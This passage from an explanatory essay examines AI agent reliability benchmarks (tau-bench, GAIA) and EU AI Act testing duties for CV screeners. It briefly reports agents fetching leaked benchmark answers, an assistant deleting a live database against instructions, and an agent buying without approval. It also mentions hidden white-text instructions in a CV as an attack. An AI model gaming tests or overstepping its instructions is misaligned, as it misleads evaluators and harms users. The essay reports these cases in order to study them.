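Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed task in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score, in the form used here, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0.

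The table compares two invented agents that each solve 65 of 100 tasks.

| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% confident on 60 tasks, of which it solves 45, and 50% confident on 40, of which it solves 20 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| B: 65% confident on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A company using agent A could have a person check the 40 low-confidence tasks and catch 20 of the 35 failures. Yet only the Brier score counts towards the overall reliability score, so the two agents tie.

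Asking an agent for its confidence is a crude method, but Rabanser and colleagues chose it because customers of commercial models usually can't see the internal probabilities that more sophisticated methods need.

### Gains between 2024 and 2026

The overall score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The table shows three of the 15 models. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

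| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
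| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1 percent for GPT-5.5, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.84.

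The gain in reliability looks small partly because even the worst model started at 0.69, so no model could gain more than 0.31. The distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. The share of failed attempts fell by about two thirds, so reliability still lagged, but by less than the headline suggests.

The gain between these two models came mostly from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82. Robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and consistency stayed at 0.72.

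This is partly because a model that fails a task every time counts as consistent on that task. The dashboard's τ-bench figures for these models fit three attempts per task, although the paper describes five. Assuming three attempts, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks and failed at least 16 of them every time. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and succeeded every time on 18 or 19. Despite this difference in success, their outcome consistency scores are close, at 0.76 and 0.83 respectively.

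Low accuracy also guarantees a fairly high consistency score. A model that succeeds on 12.9 percent of attempts can't score below 0.55, however its successes are spread, while one that succeeds on 62.8 percent could score as low as 0.07. This measure therefore depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

Another of the 15 models was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 on GAIA, at 68.5 percent, but less erratic, with an outcome consistency of 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. The different temperature settings could also have contributed, as could the credit that models get for failing a task every time.

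### Rewording, confidence and rule-breaking

The models differed more in how they handled reworded prompts than in how they handled faults or format changes. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. No model scored below 0.91 when formats changed, and all but one scored at least 0.95 when tools failed. Most recent models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where an instruction can lead to only a few sensible actions. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

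Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures but perform worse when a request is rephrased. The contrast may be partly an artefact of the testing software, which handled most of the faults before they reached the agents.

GPT-5.2 was the exception in the fault test, scoring 0.62 on GAIA. That result accounts for much of the apparent improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. With a perfect fault score, GPT-5.2's overall reliability on GAIA would have been about 0.76, only 0.03 below GPT-5.5's, although GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate.

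Calibration improved a great deal, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So an agent can get better at estimating its overall success rate without getting better at picking out its failures.

Higher accuracy raises the Brier score as well. An agent that always reported its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 if it solved half its tasks and 0.84 if it solved 80 percent. GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.844 on τ-bench and would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5 percent confidence every time.

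Newer models also broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku followed all of them in 36 percent of τ-bench attempts, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.2 and 94 percent for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

### Flawed tasks and leaked answers

The researchers discarded 24 τ-bench tasks for faults that included wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The table compares GPT-5.2's results at its highest reasoning setting with and without these tasks, showing how much a bad oracle can distort the scores. The figures come from the preprint's results, on Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

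| | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Compliance | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Calibration improves because an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if it is wrongly marked as failing. Across the models, predictability and safety scores almost always rose, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key can even raise consistency, since an agent that gives the right answer every time is marked wrong every time.

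The researchers removed the flawed tasks instead of repairing them. If those tasks were also harder than the rest, some of the 16-point rise in accuracy came from an easier test.

Before the final version of the study, the researchers found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA's tasks. Each task's folder included a file with the correct answer, and some agents went straight to websites that had copied the whole test. An agent that looked up the answer on every attempt would have seemed accurate and perfectly consistent. Missing software had also made the agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as consistent too. The researchers removed the answers, blocked the best-known copies and fixed the software.

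### Safety as a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly than freedom from intolerable harm. They mean how often an agent breaks operational rules and how serious the violations are:

Safety = 1 − (share of attempts with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an attempt has several violations, only the worst counts. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of its τ-bench attempts, and the average severity in those attempts was 0.60, so its score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or about 0.96. Because the average severity was above 0.5, at least one violation must have been high-severity.

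The researchers leave the safety score out of overall reliability because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, a drop in safety from 1.00 to 0.98 would lower the total by only 0.005, which an agent could offset by keeping its costs slightly more even. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead, but don't propose a limit.

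This is the right decision, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a fatal violation in 2 percent of tasks scores 1 − 0.02 × 1, or 0.98, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 8 percent of tasks (1 − 0.08 × 0.25). The agents differ on the score's two components. Compliance is 0.98 for the first agent and 0.92 for the second, while harm severity, where higher is better, is 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

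The weights make the problem worse, because deleting a company's database counts only four times as much as a minor slip. The instructions to GPT-4o also class security problems and exposed personal data as "high" severity (6 to 8 out of 10), but the formula gives those scores the medium weight.

Aviation regulators handle this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A benchmark of this size is too small to show that an agent fails that rarely. If an agent made 78 independent attempts without a severe violation, its true rate of severe violations could still be almost 4 percent.

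Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives a more basic reason for separating safety from reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that neither property implies the other, because accidents can happen when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The software met its specification, but the designers had not accounted for how it would interact with the legs.

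The same could happen with an airline's agent. Suppose the airline's rules accept a booking reference as proof of identity. The agent follows the rules every time, handles reworded requests and faults, and is rightly confident that it has completed each request. A stranger could still use the booking reference on a discarded boarding pass to cancel someone else's flight. The agent would get full marks on all twelve measures, because the compliance measure covers only written rules.

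Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not guarantee safe behaviour, but they are less cautious about two past incidents. They say their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind both before the products were released. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's approval. The claim is plausible, but the researchers did not test either product, and a tester would have had to think of including a database that the agent could delete.

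### Whether consistency is worth having

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests. In their data, the two models with accuracies of 62.8 and 68.5 percent on GAIA had outcome consistency scores of 0.60 and 0.84, a difference that a buyer could not have inferred from accuracy. They accept that separate measures might be redundant for a perfect agent, since an agent that succeeded on every attempt would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence.

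Consistency can also be undesirable. Someone who asks a chatbot for ideas doesn't want the same list each time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users drop or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. That is sensible when a company is choosing a product for its own use. But if developers choose their own weights, they can pick ones that raise their agents' scores, and nobody can compare total scores between agents.

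They also argue that the required level of reliability depends on who checks the work. When a programmer reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant, an inconsistent suggestion wastes a little time. When an agent issues refunds unattended, no one reviews its decisions. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may therefore be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) raises a more troubling objection. The paper tests whether ten models' answers were consistent with their own earlier outputs. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered it. Any other answer counted as inconsistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40 on this test and 0.89 on one where they produced a valid example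 of a concept and then had to recognise it as valid.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. They call this the consistency dilemma. Developers want a model that applies the same standards when it looks at its work again, but the models that came closest to this were more prone to known errors.

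This may be because a model that is consistently wrong about a symptom makes the same error when writing advice and when checking it. The evidence is an association across only ten models, so other differences between them could be responsible. It also concerns agreement between writing and checking, whereas Rabanser and colleagues scored repeated attempts. Still, outcome consistency has a similar limitation, since an agent that makes the same mistake five times gets a perfect score.

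In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found contrary evidence. They put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They measured how much the model's answers shifted over 30 samples with such sentences and 30 without. Across six benchmarks, stable answers were more likely to be correct. Stability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.92 for arithmetic problems, but only 0.60 for high-school statistics questions.

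These results are compatible. Stable answers may be more likely to be correct than unstable ones from the same model, while a model that gives stable answers more often may also repeat its mistakes more often. Stability can help a company decide which answers to check, but it can't replace a check by a person or system that doesn't share the model's misconceptions.

Wu and colleagues also tested models' ratings of their own confidence, the kind Rabanser and colleagues used. The ratings had a discrimination of 0.49 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agreed gave a discrimination of 0.58 to 0.86. A company that already runs a task several times to measure consistency could use the agreement between attempts as its confidence signal, though repeated attempts cost more and are impractical when each one issues a refund.

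### What the twelve measures omit

Rabanser and colleagues studied ordinary variation and accidental faults. They did not test attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page for the agent to find. They also did not test whether an agent pursues aims its user does not share, and an agent with harmful aims could still be consistent, robust and well calibrated.

None of the measures covers fairness either. The researchers calculated them over all tasks together, so the scores would not show whether one group of customers received worse service. Testers could calculate all twelve measures separately for each group, or change only the customer's name, as in the call-centre study. They would first have to write suitable versions of the τ-bench tasks.

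## European law and technical standards as reliability requirements

Companies are not obliged to run tests like the Rufus audit or the twelve agent measures. In 2021, Tan and colleagues hoped that reliability tests would become a legal requirement, but they found the laws then in draft too vague. They wrote that companies were using whichever definition of fairness seemed most reasonable "or perhaps easiest to implement", and argued that regulation would have to be more specific to be meaningful.

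The European Union has since passed its AI Act, published in July 2024. The Act's main testing duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in education and recruitment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay.

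### The duties, applied to a CV screener

Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes CV review and candidate ranking as typical high-risk uses. If a program reads CVs and recommends which applicants to interview, having a manager sign off each decision would not necessarily exempt it, because the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much influence a system actually has.

The Act calls the company that develops and sells the program its provider. Four articles cover most of what the provider has to test.

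| Article | Duty | What it leaves open for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | The metric, the number of CVs and the pass mark |
| 10 | Use representative data and examine it for bias | Which groups to compare, and how many CVs from each |
| 15 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness | Which changes to a CV the program must withstand, and how well |
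| 72 | Monitor the system after sale | What to record, and which failure rate calls for a correction |

The rule closest to DOCTOR is in *Article 9*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Providers must test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For the CV screener, a provider might require that changing the applicant's name alter at most 2 percent of recommendations, with 95 percent confidence. It would then need to test at least 149 independent CVs and find no altered recommendations, or test a larger sample if a few were altered. The article does not specify a confidence level or a sample size.

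Choosing the threshold first stops a provider from setting the pass mark just below a result it has already seen, but Article 9 doesn't limit how many times the provider can repeat the test. If a screener that ought to fail has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests.

The provider also chooses how to combine the results. Suppose it makes five versions of each of 1,000 CVs, changing only the name, and the recommendation changes for 150 of the 5,000 versions, an average rate of 3 percent. If those 150 versions came from 150 different CVs, 15 percent of applicants would have received a different recommendation under at least one other name. The screener would meet a 5 percent limit on the average-case score but exceed it on the worst-case score. Either score seems to fit the wording of Article 9.

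Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges. For recruitment systems, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wants to sell the product is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tan and colleagues had wanted a regulator to run its own hidden tests, separate from those of the development team and the company.

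### Data, bias and robustness

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to suit the people and place where the system will be used, which is close to the argument for separate user profiles. A provider that trained its screener on British CVs and now sells it in Poland can't rely on British test data alone. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them.

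To compare groups, the provider needs to know who belongs to them, but CVs rarely state ethnicity or disability. The original Article 10 let providers process such sensitive data to detect bias. The 2026 amendment replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. The Act therefore addresses, at least for testing, a problem that could not be solved for the imagined violence detector. The provider still has to find applicants willing to give the information.

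Most of Article 10 concerns the data rather than the program's decisions, and a program can still learn to discriminate from representative data. A screener trained on recruiters' past decisions could copy their prejudice against second-language grammar, just as an essay scorer can copy its human markers. An invariance test on the finished screener could expose this bias. Article 10's duty to "detect, prevent and mitigate" bias gives the provider a reason to run such a test, though the article doesn't name any particular one.

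The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy and robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise when people use them. This clearly covers typos in a CV. But a CV contains no error if it is written in correct Irish English or in the plain sentences of someone who learned English as an adult, and Tan and colleagues objected to treating such writing as noise. A provider that read Article 15 narrowly could test typos and leave dialect to the bias examination under Article 10, where it might get less attention.

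The article also requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. For a CV screener, one example is white text on a white background instructing the model to recommend the applicant. If the program keeps learning after sale, the provider must guard against feedback loops. Such a loop could form if the provider retrained the screener on the people employers hired after following its advice.

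Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. This resembles the extra section that Tan and colleagues wanted on model cards. However, the article sets no minimum accuracy, and it leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes how little attention the provisions had received.

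### Monitoring after sale

The provider's duties continue after employers start using the screener. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an annotated copy of that article, includes the Act's definition of post-market monitoring, which is that providers collect and review experience from a system's use to see whether anything needs immediate correction. Article 72 makes this monitoring compulsory, and Article 9 requires providers to use the results when they reassess the risks. These rules resemble the last two steps of DOCTOR, except that DOCTOR includes the people affected in the review.

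For a CV screener, the most natural data to collect would be misleading, because employers can report how well the people they hired are doing but learn nothing about the good applicants the program rejected. A provider could ask some employers to hold extra interviews with a random sample of rejected applicants, so that the data would also include the screener's false rejections.

The new duties may never apply to some screeners. According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Zhao recommended listing in advance the changes that call for a new test. Such a list would also have legal consequences here, because a provider that replaces the language model in an old screener may disagree with a regulator about whether that is a significant design change.

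### The European standards in late 2026

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard complies with the rules it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

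CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The table shows how far the relevant standards had progressed, with "prEN" marking a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026 |
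| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry in 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft dated November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating NLP systems | Public enquiry, September to November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began August 2026 |

Only the first is finished. CEN-CENELEC (2026) announced it in July as the first standard supporting the Act, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable as a harmonised standard. It concerns a company's procedures, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. A provider could have excellent procedures for testing its screener and still choose an easy test.

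The risk management standard is meant to support Article 9, so it is the most likely place for rules on choosing thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gave the end of July as the close of the standard's public enquiry. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, set a later comment period, from 11 September to 11 November.

The accuracy and robustness standards, originally planned as a single document, are furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists part 2 of the series as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, calls part 2 "Transparency" and lists no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN then recorded separate new projects for accuracy and robustness, both starting on 4 August 2026. Later that month,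 neither entry had a draft attached.

That start date is 16 months before the duties apply to CV screeners. The bias standard took about two years to go from project start to draft, and ISO/IEC 23282 took 31 months. At those speeds, drafts on accuracy and robustness would appear between August 2028 and March 2029, and final versions later. The committees may be faster this time because they have the acceleration measures and perhaps some text from the abandoned joint document. But Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

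Even if an accuracy standard is published on time, it is unlikely to set a passing score for CV screeners. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards work, describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector".

The bias standard, prEN 18283, may also be limited by its scope. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* entry describes the standard as covering measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". The deployer is whoever uses the system, here the employer. If the specification never mentions second-language grammar, a provider might argue that the assessment need not cover a penalty for it. Discrimination law would still apply, but the applicant would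 first have to notice the problem.

### What ISO/IEC 23282 measures

The standard closest to reliability testing is ISO/IEC DIS 23282, *Artificial Intelligence — Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it as a draft international standard that Europe plans to adopt under the same number, with comments open from 4 September to 4 November 2026. *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), from the Finnish standards body SFS, gives the same deadline.

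Its purpose, according to DIN, is to measure the quality of a system's results to assess "functional suitability". This means providing the functions people need. ISO/IEC 25010, the standard that sets out software engineering's usual list of quality characteristics, lists functional suitability separately from reliability.

The DIN table of contents fits that purpose. It lists measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, then methods for human raters, then dozens of tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. One chapter covers systems made of several components, which would help with cases like the retrievers that failed on typos. The table has no heading for robustness, bias, pass marks, essay scoring or recruitment.

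The draft does include ranking, the task a CV screener performs. One of its measures is precision at K, the share of the top K results that are correct. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 are suitable. If the screener's top ten includes eight of them, its precision at 10 is 80 percent. Its recall at 10 is the share of all suitable applicants who made the top ten, here 8 of 20, or 40 percent.

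Now suppose that ten of the suitable applicants are native speakers of the language they wrote in and ten are not, and that all eight suitable applicants in the top ten are native speakers. Recall is 80 percent for the first group and zero for the second, but overall precision and recall do not change. A common formula for these scores is still useful, because a buyer can compare two products only if their providers calculated the scores the same way. But someone else has to require the provider to calculate them for each group and to repeat the test on reworded CVs.

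### Voluntary testing in the United States and Singapore

Two voluntary programmes emphasise reliability more than the draft standard does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness, and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. Its definition of reliability is close to the one Tan and colleagues used.

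NIST asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to document how far the test results apply beyond the test conditions. For the CV screener, that would mean recording that the provider had tested it only on British CVs. The framework is voluntary, and it has no pass marks either, because each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

Calling reliability the base makes sense as practical advice, since a screener that gives random answers can't be fair to individual applicants. But it goes too far as a claim about safety, for the reasons Leveson gives.

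In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the country's media and technology regulator. The pilot produced evidence from working products by pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

The testers reported that the risks worth testing depended on the application, and that identifying them took considerable effort at the start. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so people and language models had to write realistic and difficult cases. Checking only the final output was often not enough, and looking at intermediate steps helped locate faults. People could not mark enough answers, so the testers also needed language models as judges, which had to be carefully designed and calibrated against human ratings.

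These findings agree with much of the research on typos in retrieval systems and on judging models. They also give reason to doubt that a standard could supply one ready-made test for all language systems. But the participants were volunteers, probably more interested in testing than most companies, and each pair designed its own tests. The pilot could show that such testing is feasible, but not whether one application was more reliable than another or whether any was reliable enough.

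### Fixed or local thresholds

A common threshold would make products comparable. Suppose one provider declares that its hiring screener is 94 percent accurate, measured by agreement with recruiters, and another declares 90 percent, measured by correct predictions of who later did well in the job. Both have declared a level and a metric, as Article 15 requires, but an employer can't tell from these figures which screener is better.

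A numerical limit would also make the law easier to enforce. If an inspector finds that changing an applicant's name alters 6 percent of a screener's recommendations, the inspector now has to argue that this is not an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the provider can disagree. With a legal maximum of 2 percent, they would argue only about whether the test was sound, which is much easier to settle.

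The best argument for local thresholds is that the same failure rate can cause different amounts of harm. One employer might use the screener to decide the order in which staff read every application, and another might reject the bottom half automatically. An altered recommendation would matter little to an applicant at the first firm but could lose them a job at the second. The dimensions that need testing also vary by place. Tan and colleagues insisted that requirements reflect "local concerns", and an EU-wide list could easily omit a dialect that matters in one region.

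Supporters of local tests also point out that developers can tune a system to pass a known test, as the retraining experiment with Morpheus suggested. This is a good reason to keep the test inputs secret, but it isn't an argument against a public pass mark. A regulator could publish the dimension, the formula and the threshold, then generate new CVs for each test. Under the Act, though, the provider of a recruitment system does its own testing before sale, so no test is hidden from it at that stage.

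The two kinds of threshold can work together if the fixed one is a minimum. A European standard could require every CV screener to pass tests on names and common spelling errors. It would state the formula, sample size and confidence level, and set a minimum accuracy and a limit on failures for each group. Employers and local advocates could then add dimensions or demand a stricter limit, but not a looser one. Tan and colleagues proposed something close to this, though they also wanted the regulatory burden to match the potential for harm, since heavy regulation of every application could slow innovation.

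Setting the minimum would still mean deciding how many applicants a screener may treat differently because of their names, which is a question of values rather than engineering. *Standardised bias?*, a paper on the European standards bodies' role in the Act, discusses the limits of standardisation under the headings of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the process.

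Outsiders have some influence on the standards. CEN-CENELEC reports that the European Trade Union Confederation took part in the work on risk management and submitted proposals on the bias standard during a five-week consultation. Unions are the kind of advocate that Tan and colleagues wanted to involve, though they mostly represent people who already have jobs rather than the unemployed applicants a CV screener harms most.
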